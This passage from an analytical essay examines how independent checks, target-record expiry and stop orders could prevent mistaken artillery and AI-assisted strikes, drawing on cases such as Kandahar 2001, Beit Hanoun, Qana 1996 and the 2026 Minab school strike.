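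Reports on a September 1989 accident in Oklahoma leave a similar gap. A howitzer shell overshot the target area and landed 10 to 15 feet behind soldiers in formation at a rifle range. Deseret News' *Errant shell kills 3 soldiers, hurts 23 in Oklahoma* appeared while the cause was under investigation. According to a later news report, which ArtyEngineer (2008) reposted on a military forum, Army investigators charged two of the gunners, but the base commander decided against a court-martial. The charges suggest that the investigators blamed a mistake at the gun, but they do not establish what the mistake was or which check failed to catch it.

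A wrong charge can also come from further up the chain. The US Army's *Special Operational Report* (1968), on American friendly-fire casualties in Vietnam, describes a battery that fired charge 7 when the computed charge was 4, after the double check and readback of commands between the FDC and the officer at the guns broke down. The shells hit an American base camp, killing one soldier and wounding 37. If the crew had heard "charge 7" as its order, counting the bags would not have caught the error, because the count would have matched the order.

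### The bomb north of Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a command post north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. The post held American soldiers and their Afghan allies, among them Hamid Karzai, who soon became the country's interim leader. The bomb killed three Americans and five or six Afghans. The Air Force controller on the ground did the same job as an artillery observer, locating the target and sending its coordinates.

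*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) reported an explanation from one unnamed senior defence official. The controller had used a GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban outpost for a Navy jet, in degrees, minutes and seconds. A few minutes later he calculated it again for the B-52, whose crew needed decimal degrees. Then the receiver's battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own location, and he sent those coordinates to the bomber without realising what they were.

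The official inquiry was still open six days after that article, according to BBC News' *Pentagon admits friendly fire errors* (2002). So the battery story is a detailed and plausible account from someone in a position to know, but it is not an official finding.

If this account is right, readback could not have prevented the strike. The crew would have repeated the numbers correctly, and a second computation would have sent the bomb, which Loeb describes as extremely accurate, to the same place.

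Comparing the location with the one the controller had already sent the Navy jet for the same outpost might have exposed the error, but the two were in different formats, which made a mismatch hard to see. In an invented example, a latitude of 31° 36′ 18″ is the same as 31.605°, and a place one kilometre further north is at about 31.614°. Few people under fire would notice that 31.614° does not match 31° 36′ 18″, but a computer set up to compare the two locations would detect the mismatch immediately.

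The simpler check is to compare the target with the positions of friendly troops. The US Marine Corps' *Supporting Arms Observer, Spotter, and Controller* (1998) lists the same type of GPS receiver in an artillery observer team's equipment, and tells the team to know its own location to within 100 metres and report it regularly. Anyone who had the Kandahar controller's position on a map could have seen that the target was in the same place. Software could also flag any target that coincides with the position of the person or device that reported it.

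### Beit Hanoun

Early on 8 November 2006, Israeli 155 mm shells hit a crowded residential area of Beit Hanoun, in northern Gaza, killing 19 civilians and wounding more than 50. Israel said the cause was technical. The main public examination of the shelling is *Human Rights Situation in Palestine and Other Occupied Arab Territories*, the report of a UN Human Rights Council mission led by Archbishop Desmond Tutu.

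In the Israeli account, the artillery fired 24 shells at two places near the town to disrupt expected rocket launches. The first 12 landed as intended, but six of the second 12 landed 450 metres from their target. The Israeli foreign ministry blamed a "rare and severe failure in the artillery fire-control system", which produced incorrect ranges that nobody noticed.

The mission's evidence conflicts with this account. It found that at least 12 shells, rather than six, hit the area around one street over about half an hour. It received no evidence that shells had landed in a nearby field beforehand. Most residents had been asleep or at prayer, which would have been odd just after heavy shelling 450 metres away. Palestinian police explosives experts also concluded that six shells came from the east and six from the south-east, which would mean two batteries fired rather than one.

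The shelling of Beit Hanoun and the deaths it caused are well established, but the technical fault is not. The mission arrived 18 months after the shelling without Israel's cooperation, so it could not examine the guns, the computers or the records. Israel had not published its own investigation and did not answer the mission's requests for it.

If the fire-control system did fail, an ordinary second check might have missed the failure, because two operators who read the same false range from the same system will agree. The Israeli investigation reportedly recommended that people, as well as the radar, track where the shells fall. That would be much closer to an independent check, because an observer can see shells exploding in a street without relying on the fire-control system. An observer would also have had time to notice, since video shows the last three shells landing about a minute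 and a quarter apart.

The mission also criticised a reported decision earlier in 2006 to reduce the safety zone for artillery fire from 300 metres to 100. It said a 155 mm shell can cause casualties up to 300 metres away, so the smaller zone left civilians exposed even to accurate fire. But if Israel's account is correct, the houses hit were roughly 450 metres from the intended target, so their presence would not have ruled out firing even under the old limit. A safety zone allows for the blast and normal spread of shells, but it offers little protection if the range is wrong.

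### What a second computation can settle

Recomputation should carry over well to the parts of AI targeting that resemble a firing calculation. A second person or program can measure a recommended target's coordinates again from the original image, check that they were converted correctly between formats and that the weapon's settings follow from them, and calculate how far the target lies from friendly troops or a no-fire area. Each of these checks has one right answer, which the second person or program can reach independently. Software can do most of them for every mission, and may well do them better than people, who get tired.

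The second program needs its own source for the coordinates. If it takes them from the recommendation, it repeats the weakness of the Royal Majesty's chart, even if it calculates everything else correctly. It will also confirm a building's exact position even when an out-of-date target record describes the building wrongly.

Recomputing the firing data, even perfectly, does not show that the target is lawful. If the trucks belong to a farmers' cooperative, two teams could independently arrive at 655 mils and the gun would still be aimed at farmers. Whether the attack is lawful depends on what the trucks are, what destroying them would achieve and what harm it would do to civilians nearby. A second person can examine the evidence on these questions and may change the outcome, but cannot look up the answer in a firing table.

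Judging from how checks appear on a screen, a hurried reviewer could misread a file marked "verified". The word may mean only that two programs agree about the coordinates, but the reviewer could take it to mean target verification, which is confirming from current evidence that the object is a lawful military target. Separate entries for "location checked" and "identity checked", each with the name of the person or system responsible and the source used, would make that mistake less likely.

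### Whether a second model is independent

An army might answer some of these doubts by having a second AI model examine each target. This helps to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes. Two models from different companies may still examine the same satellite image, with the same blur and shadow across the truck. They may also have learned from the same labelled pictures, which could contain labelling mistakes or too few examples of farm machinery. A second model that reads the first model's label and summarizes the case adds no separate evidence of what the object is. These are inferences from how such models learn, not results measured on targeting software.

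The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, software flagged 18 of 20 rocket launchers and 49 of 980 other vehicles, so about 27% of its recommendations were right. Suppose the army adds a second model with the same error rates and passes on only the vehicles that both models flag. If each model flags a given kind of vehicle with probability p, and their results have a correlation of ρ, then both flag it with probability

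p² + ρp(1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means you can't predict one model's mistakes from the other's, and a correlation of 1 means the two models always give the same answer.

| Correlation between the models | Launchers both flag | Other vehicles both flag | Share of joint recommendations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 17.1 | 25.7 | 40% |
| 1 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

If the two models' errors are independent, adding the second model turns a poor list into a fairly good one but misses about two more launchers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the vehicles on the list are still not launchers, even though both models identified every one of them as a launcher. Each model's accuracy figures are the same in all three rows, so a commander cannot judge from those figures alone how reliable the models' agreement is. To measure that, the army would have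 to run both models on vehicles it has already identified, including the civilian trucks common in the area, and count how often both get the same vehicle wrong.

A different kind of sensor often provides a more independent check than a second model analyzing the same image. A heat sensor, for example, may expose an inflatable decoy that looks real on two cameras. But if software uses the first sensor's coordinates to decide which radio signal or heat source belongs to the target, an error in those coordinates can cause it to match the second sensor's evidence to the wrong object.

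Two independent sensors can also be right about where a weapon is without showing whose it is. In the Vietnam incident, the commander of the base camp hit by the charge 7 shells assumed that the enemy was attacking. A radar operator then detected mortars firing from outside the camp and reported incoming rounds. An observer in a tower saw six to eight flashes in the same direction. Both had found real mortars, but these belonged to a neighbouring American division and their rounds were landing outside the camp. Neither the radar nor the flashes could show whose mortars they were. The neighbouring division should have provided that information, but it had not reported the positions of all its firing units.

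Officers seem to have found radar locations persuasive in other cases too. In The Mighty Ninth's *Artillery Incident Reports*, a collection circulated to warn artillery units about mistakes, one officer recalls giving permission to fire despite some objections. Some of the shells landed in a refugee camp, and the officer cites the radar's fix on the location as a major factor in the decision.

The neighbouring division in the Vietnam incident refused permission for counterfire against the mortars. When the radar kept indicating incoming rounds, the requesting division told its batteries to aim at the mortars anyway. The batteries had no radar or view of the flashes, but they checked the target's location and objected that it lay in a no-fire zone. According to the US Army report, their division's artillery commander decided to fire two minutes later, and 34 rounds killed 12 people and wounded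 40 in and around a friendly installation.

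## Verifying the target again before firing

Two teams can compute the same correct coordinates for a building without discovering that it stopped being a military target ten years earlier. Discovering that requires target verification based on evidence of what the building is now. On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck a primary school in the city of Minab that US target records apparently still listed as part of a naval base.

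### The duty to verify

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. On a plain reading, this covers a commander who approves a target recommendation, but not a gun crew that only applies the settings it is given.

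The United States has not joined the treaty, but *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty. It also cites Article 52, which defines a military objective by "the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building correctly identified as a military objective in 2012 may not be one in 2026. When in doubt about a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

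The US Department of Defense has its own Law of War Manual, which requires "feasible precautions" to verify targets, a slightly softer phrase than "everything feasible". In her second Lieber Institute article, Ezekannagha quotes the manual's examples:

- reviewing how accurate and reliable the information behind the identification is
- checking the location against lists of protected and sensitive sites
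- reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, and whenever new information or changed circumstances call for it
- gathering more information, for instance by looking at the target from a surveillance aircraft
- confirming during the attack that the object is the intended target

The manual does not define a "reasonable interval", and what is feasible depends on the time available. Ezekannagha argues that the law allows forces to take fewer precautions in reactive counterfire, where time is short, than in attacks that staff plan in advance. According to Just Security, the data on a target must at least be reasonably current.

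### Watching a target and looking one up

In the invented mission, the artillery observer verifies the three trucks by continuing to watch them. If a school bus pulls up, the observer sees it and can stop the mission.

A target in a database has no observer. Its entry records a judgment that somebody made on a particular day, and the entry stays the same when the building changes. The judgment may have been sound when it was made, but unless the screen shows the date of the evidence, it will look just as reliable ten years later.

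A simple calculation shows how quickly old records go wrong. Suppose that a fraction h of military buildings passes into civilian use each year. The chance that a building has changed in the t years since anyone looked is

1 − (1 − h)^t.

The table applies this to a list of 1,000 buildings, using two invented rates of change.

| Time since anyone looked | Now civilian, if 1 in 1,000 changes each year | Now civilian, if 1 in 100 changes each year |
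|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| One year | 1 | 10 |
| Seven years | 7 | 68 |
| Twelve years | 12 | 114 |

Even at the lower rate, a list that nobody has checked for seven years would contain about seven civilian buildings. Every one of those entries could have been right when an analyst wrote it.

### The school at Minab

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence was built between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and play areas appeared on the asphalt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, notes that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

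Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked next door, and others came from local families, mostly from the Baluch minority. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the morning of the attack, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Some parents were at the school when the missiles arrived.

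The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, while one father told the Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when it was hit. A UN fact-finding mission places the strike between 10:30 and 11:30. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and found that missiles hit the school twice. The second strike hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Just Security describes three strikes, and the Associated Press could not verify the number.

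Counts of the dead also differ. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media later gave 168. The Associated Press reports that figure as the total, but Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children killed, along with 14 adults. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Airwars has the best-documented count because it identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total between 157 and 168.

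The UN mission, a panel of independent experts, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. This finding is compatible with the American account of a mistake, since a crew can aim precisely at a building that its commanders have misidentified. If the mission is right, every check on the firing data could have succeeded without preventing the strike on the school.

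### How the record stayed wrong

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab building's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The rule assigning responsibility did little good if people inside the system were unsure who was responsible.

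The New York Times reported in March, citing people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry, that the DIA's data still labelled the school as a military target. Officers at Central Command used the data to create the coordinates. The Washington Post's sources described the label differently, and one said the record listed the building as a factory. Officers are supposed to check older DIA data against newer imagery, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had. Iran's navy had been a fairly low priority for the agency.

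Yet an analyst had flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no connection to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account. At least one other intelligence database also lacked a connection to the official one. The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates, and its replacement is years late.

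Several reviews of the building also failed to correct the record. The Decoder reports that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it came from about 2019, several years after the fence and public entrances appeared, so newer pictures might not have helped much. The reviewers already had evidence of a school, but somebody had to compare it with an earlier picture and ask whether the building was still part of the base. Albergotti (2026) similarly argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the label.

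Checking a no-strike list, one of the manual's precautions, might not have helped either. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. A reviewer could have checked one outdated record against another and found no conflict.

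### The warnings and the approval

The software staff used to develop the targets apparently displayed the age of the data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, based on three sources, that the platform contained alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again. Senior commanders went ahead despite the alerts. Two of the sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

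This is the most damaging allegation about the strike, and it comes from unnamed people. It is unclear how many other targets carried the same alert. If most of the old records did, a commander would have learned very little from it about any one building, and overriding it could easily have become routine. Analysts reportedly could not update everything before the attack began.

Normally, somebody nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would also have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The Decoder describes a further, optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is still unclear whether Central Command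 did this vetting, and three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted.

The lawyers alone probably could not have saved the school at Minab. As Just Security notes, a legal review that starts from the DIA's old label would not reveal the error, and that label may have predated the fence.

### How much AI had to do with it

American forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System. According to the Washington Post, the system suggested targets with their coordinates and worked with Anthropic's language model Claude. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. People disagree about what difference AI made to the school, but nobody seriously disputes that it was part of the process.

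In March, officials told The New York Times that the error looked like an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had gathered intelligence and built target lists over many years. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school. The compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that long predated Maven, while the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

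Bloomberg reported in September on the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, citing people involved in it. As EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises that account, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

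The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it. Maven then carried the label into a new list, and some of the people reading the list trusted it. Just Security had earlier suggested that software may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". Bloomberg's sources had the advantage of having taken part in the inquiry, and they spoke months later, but they are anonymous and may have their own reasons for stressing the software's part or a colleague's.

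It is also hard to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven, because an old record and misplaced trust can lead to a mistaken strike without such software. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, the military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

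AI seems more likely to have mattered through its speed. A staff that can assemble a target list in minutes has to set aside time for verification, because building the list no longer provides that time. In the older process, someone spending an hour on a target file might have noticed the painted playground by accident. This is an inference, but it fits the view of the former officials O'Connor cites, who said the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, while people may have been unable to keep up.

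Officials have also insisted that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. They are probably right, but a person can make that decision without verifying the target. A commander who approved a list containing the school made a decision about a naval facility that was no longer there.

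### The inquiries

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April, but Central Command held on to them. Cohen reported in July that only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still choosing targets in Iran might have used it to avoid another mistake. The DIA had not received the usual order to fully review the intelligence after the strike. One official said the independent investigation replaced that review, but another of Cohen's sources said both could have happened at the same time.

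Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump continued to question American responsibility. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication of the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections, and on 23 October EconoTimes wrote that the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The elections were on 3 November, and the report seems not to have been published since.

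In September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a second Iranian city. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The case that the United States breached the narrower duty to verify is strong even without the unpublished findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security found the strike hard to reconcile with the duty, since the building could not move and ordinary satellite pictures showed what it had become. The main defence would be that feasibility depends on time and staff, which are scarce when a war begins. However, the United States chose when to begin this war and had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

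### Letting AI check the old records

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which built Maven, have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases, and some defence officials doubt the changes will prevent another such strike.

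Software ought to be good at finding changes between old and new images of a target. Before Minab, reviewers could request a computer comparison, but according to Albergotti they normally did so only when they had noticed something odd. Running the comparison on every target would be an obvious improvement, because it could catch changes that reviewers had missed.

The gain could be large. If the software detects 90% of the seven buildings now in civilian use on the list of 1,000, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 993, it will flag about 56 in all (0.9 × 7 + 0.05 × 993). Analysts could investigate those in 28 hours, at 30 minutes each, and on average less than one civilian building would remain on the list.

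A screen might mark the other 944 buildings "no anomaly found", and a hurried reviewer might read that as "verified". But software can find no anomaly because it compared last week's picture with an old one and found no change, or because it had no recent picture to compare. It might also have counted the DIA's label as evidence, in which case the record would help to confirm itself. The screen should distinguish between these results and show "not checked" where there was no evidence.

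AI checks would also not fix the most serious reported failure at Minab, where the strike went ahead even though an analyst had recorded the change of use and the targeting platform had displayed a warning that its data were old. A better detector produces more warnings, but these help only if somebody has to act on them. Maven also cannot correct the official record, so an analyst who discovers a school through Maven still has to make sure the database is corrected. Otherwise the same building may be listed as a target again in the next plan.

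### When a target should expire

To properly verify a target, a reviewer needs dated evidence showing when somebody last observed it, not just when somebody last opened or approved its file. Several reviews of the Minab building left the record uncorrected. If each review had reset the date on the file, an old identification would have looked recent.

The check also needs a source outside the original record, such as a current image, a map, a business listing or a person who knows the town. Reuters reportedly found the Minab school in a list of Iranian businesses. One source may not be enough. A picture taken on a Friday, when Iranian schools are closed, would show an empty yard. An enemy might also paint a playground on the roof of a barracks, but that would be a reason to look for longer, because it is much harder to fake children arriving every morning.

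Finally, the system should automatically remove a target from any attack list once the evidence for it reaches a set age, and keep it off until somebody verifies the target again. The age limit should be shorter for kinds of targets that change faster. If targets of one kind change at a rate h, and an army will accept a small probability p that a target has changed since it was last observed, the age limit should be roughly p / h.

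For example, an army might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the target has changed since it was verified. If 1 in 100 buildings changes use each year, the evidence expires after 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. If the trucks in the invented mission have a 2% chance each minute of driving off or being joined by civilians, the evidence expires after 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05 minutes, or three seconds. In practice, somebody has to be watching the trucks, as artillery arranged by keeping an observer forward.

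Nobody has measured these rates well. Choosing p also means deciding how many mistaken attacks to tolerate, and armies may be reluctant to put that in writing. They already make that choice when they leave old targets on a list, but an expiry rule would require someone to choose a number.

Commanders would want to be able to override the rule, and sometimes they should, because an old report of a missile launcher may be the only information available before it fires. But they should have to override it one target at a time and give a reason, so that they cannot dismiss every warning on a list at once. An override is much harder to justify for a building. A naval base that has stood in the same place for over a decade will still be there after an analyst checks a new picture. Leaving a building there out of the first wave might lose the army some surprise, but it could still attack the rest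 of the base.

The strongest practical objection is that verifying so many targets would take too many people. At 30 minutes each, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which 20 analysts could finish in a little over three eight-hour shifts. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the 38-day opening campaign. That is about 342 a day, or 171 hours of checking, which is a day's work for 22 people. If each check took two hours, the work would take 86 people.

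The New York Times reports that the DIA and its sister agency for satellite imagery have dozens or hundreds of analysts at the regional commands. They have other work, and not all of them can verify targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

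If a target can move, even a check made just before firing can be out of date by the time the weapon lands. A rocket spends a minute or so in the air, and in that time an enemy launcher can leave or a car can stop beside it.

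## Stopping or correcting an attack under way

Some mistakes become apparent only after an attack has begun. A school bus may pull up beside the trucks being targeted, or someone being shelled may phone to say who they are. That information saves lives only if it reaches someone who can still stop the weapon, and nobody can stop an unguided shell once it has been fired.

### The orders that stop the guns

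The U.S. Army manual on observed fire gives an observer three ways to delay or stop firing. Under "at my command", the crews load and aim, the fire direction center reports that they are ready, and nobody fires until the observer gives the command. This stays in force for the whole mission unless the observer cancels it. "Cease loading" stops the crews from loading more rounds but lets them fire those already in the guns. "Check firing" stops all firing immediately.

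The observer can request "at my command" in the call for fire, and the US Army gunnery manual lets a battalion fire direction center use it to make several batteries fire together. The observed-fire manual defines "check firing" but doesn't list who can order it. SIMCT's *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page for users of a naval gunfire training simulator, states that anyone who sees something unsafe can give the order, and that the person who gave it must cancel it before the mission continues. The US Army's *105-mm Howitzer M2A1 on Motor Carriage M7B1 and M7B2* (1954) gave gun crews a similar role by requiring every member to report promptly any mistake found after the command to fire.

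An observer's order normally travels by radio to the FDC, which passes it to the guns, but someone standing beside a gun can shout. Under the simulator's rule, one worried person can stop a battery from firing. Firing resumes only when that same person is satisfied that the danger has passed, so a commander elsewhere cannot assume that it has.

An enemy imitating an observer could also use this rule to stop the guns. The Army normally issues its code challenge only at the start of a mission, so a false "check firing" sent later might be obeyed. Even so, stopping fire needlessly usually does less harm than stopping it too late.

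Shells already in the air will land whatever anyone orders. In the invented mission, a shell is in flight for roughly half a minute. If n guns each fire r rounds a minute, d is the delay in minutes between the decision to stop and the last shot, and T is the flight time, the number of shells that still land is

n × r × (d + T).

Suppose four guns each fire four rounds a minute, and each shell takes 30 seconds to land. If an order to stop takes 15 seconds to reach the guns, another 12 shells will land after it is given (4 × 4 × 0.75). If the order takes five minutes, 88 will land, provided the guns have enough ammunition.

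### Watching the first rounds land

Adjustment gives the observer a chance to stop before the heavy fire begins. Suppose the observer of the three trucks asks to adjust fire, and the first round lands beyond them and 40 mils to the right. The observer rounds the distance to the trucks from 2.8 kilometres to 3 and multiplies by 40 to get 120 metres. The correction is "left 120, drop 400", where "drop" means closer to the observer. The second round lands short, so the observer sends "add 200". The third lands beyond the trucks again, so the observer sends "drop 100". When the fourth falls just short, the observer adds 50 metres and calls for all the guns to fire.

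If each round takes about a minute to prepare and land, the observer has watched the trucks for roughly four more minutes by the time four shells have landed. An observer who had mistaken farm workers for soldiers might notice in that time that nobody was reaching for a weapon. But the first shell can still kill, and an observer who is sure of the target may see only what they expect.

Armies adjusted fire because observers could not locate targets precisely, not to give them time to reconsider the target. According to the Army manual, a long adjustment is wasteful and lets the enemy take cover, so observers should hit with the first full volley whenever they can. Laser range finders made that easier, but they also left observers less time to notice a mistake. The same should hold for AI target recommendations, because the more precise the coordinates are, the less reason there is to fire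 a single round first and look.

In unobserved fire, nobody sees where the rounds land. The Army's procedure for a "lost" round suggests how seriously gunners once took that. When an observer expects to see or hear a shell land and cannot, the manual requires him to act. He can start a check of the data throughout the system, beginning with his own target location, ask for a smoke round or an airburst, which is easier to see, or end the mission and start again. The observer therefore treats a missing explosion as a sign that something may be wrong. Nobody gets that warning in counterfire at a radar location, because nobody expects to see the explosion.

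### The duty to cancel, and the time to do it

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The same article places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide on an attack, but it does not limit the duty to cancel to them. On a plain reading, a gun crew or drone operator who learns of the mistake and can still stop the attack must do so.

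Article 57 ties the duty to cancel an attack to what "becomes apparent," and an army that keeps watching a target will discover more reasons to cancel than one that stops watching. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians, so an attacker could hardly defend deliberately looking away. But it does not expressly require anyone to keep a camera on the target until the weapon lands.

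The time available to stop or correct an attack depends on the weapon and the staff. In an example from Ezekannagha's first Lieber Institute article, the target is 50 kilometres away. The staff work before launch takes one to two minutes at best, and the rocket's flight takes about one minute. If nobody can redirect the rocket after launch, a stop order has to arrive during the staff work. The table shows what happens as software shortens the staff work.

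| Staff work | Flight | Whole attack | Share of the attack in which a stop order can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 67% |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 33% |

All the time saved comes out of the period when people could still stop the attack. That isn't always worse for civilians. Suppose a family car might stop beside the launcher at any moment. If nobody is watching, a 90-second attack leaves half as much time for the car to arrive unnoticed as a 180-second attack does. If somebody is watching, the danger is unavoidable only during the flight, which lasts 60 seconds in both cases.

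Speed does more harm when the target was wrong from the start. A reviewer who needs 45 seconds to open the image and recognise a timber lorry has time to stop the attacks with 120 or 60 seconds of staff work, but not the one with 30. A faster chain reduces the risk that the scene changes during the attack, but it also makes a misidentification harder to catch, which an army will overlook if it measures only the seconds saved.

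### Qana, 1996

On 18 April 1996, Israeli 155 mm guns shelled the headquarters of a Fijian battalion of UN peacekeepers at Qana, in southern Lebanon. More than 800 civilians had taken shelter there, and the shells killed over 100 of them. *Letter dated 7 May 1996 from the Secretary-General* (Boutros-Ghali, 1996), addressed to the Security Council, includes an inquiry by the Secretary-General's military adviser, Major-General Franklin van Kappen, that gives the timing of the attack.

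Hezbollah fighters had fired a mortar from a spot 220 metres from the centre of the UN compound. Israeli radar detected fire from Qana at 13:52. The artillery battalion noticed that one of its two targets was close to the compound, and its commander asked Northern Command for instructions. Officers there rechecked the data and gave permission to fire. By Israel's account, one battery fired 38 shells at the mortar site between 14:07 and 14:12, and another fired 40 at a second target between 14:11 and 14:17.

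Israel later said that Northern Command had marked the compound about 100 metres too far north on its map and had forgotten to allow for the compound's size. The officers therefore believed the compound was 350 metres from the target, when the real distance was 180. They were right to check the distance, and spent part of a quarter of an hour doing so, but if this account is true, they got it wrong. Amnesty International's *Israel/Lebanon* (1996) notes that the peacekeepers received no shell warning during those 15 minutes. A call to the compound could have corrected the map and given people time to take cover.

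The Fijian peacekeepers at Qana knew at once where the shells were falling. *UN begged Israelis to halt Qana massacre* (Fisk, 1996) quotes a UN spokesman's account of the response. The Fijians reported the shelling by radio, and an officer at UN headquarters in Naqoura speed-dialled the Israeli liaison office. He told the woman who answered that Israel was shelling a position with civilians in it and asked her to get the shelling stopped. Minutes later the Israelis rang back with a shell warning for Qana. UN spokesmen said the shelling continued for minutes after their pleas.

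The UN peacekeepers were the best observers of the attack, but they were outside the artillery's chain of command, and nobody on the UN side could order the battery to "check firing." Their request to stop had to go by radio and then by telephone, through a liaison office, to someone who could give that order. The battery aimed at the mortar site was firing between seven and eight shells a minute, so each minute spent relaying the request allowed more shells to be fired.

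A more direct signal may have worked nine days earlier. According to Amnesty International, mortar rounds from a position held by Israel or its Lebanese allies landed inside a UN checkpoint south of Tyre. The peacekeepers fired a red flare, and the mortar fire then shifted north. One incident is not enough to establish that the flare caused the shift, but anyone watching the checkpoint could have seen the flare without waiting for a liaison office to relay a message.

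Qana is an imperfect example because the shelling may not have been a mistake. Van Kappen found two clusters of impacts, with centres about 140 metres apart, and witnesses who had noticed the fire shift from the mortar site to the compound. Almost all the air bursts were over or near the compound. He thought gross technical or procedural errors were an unlikely explanation, but he could not rule them out. Amnesty International concluded that Israel had attacked the compound intentionally.

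Israel insisted that the shelling was an accident. It first denied that any drone had been in the area, then said one had been flying elsewhere and reached Qana only at 14:31. Van Kappen had seen a video showing a drone over the area during the shelling, and that type of drone could transmit live pictures. A faster telephone line would have changed nothing if the attack was deliberate, but if it was a mistake, somebody with live pictures might have noticed it before the UN called.

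An order to stop firing may not reach every gun quickly. A reporter for The Independent, driving to Qana, heard the UN announce that Israel had halted all shelling in the peacekeepers' zone. Two minutes later, Irish troops there radioed that they were under Israeli fire.

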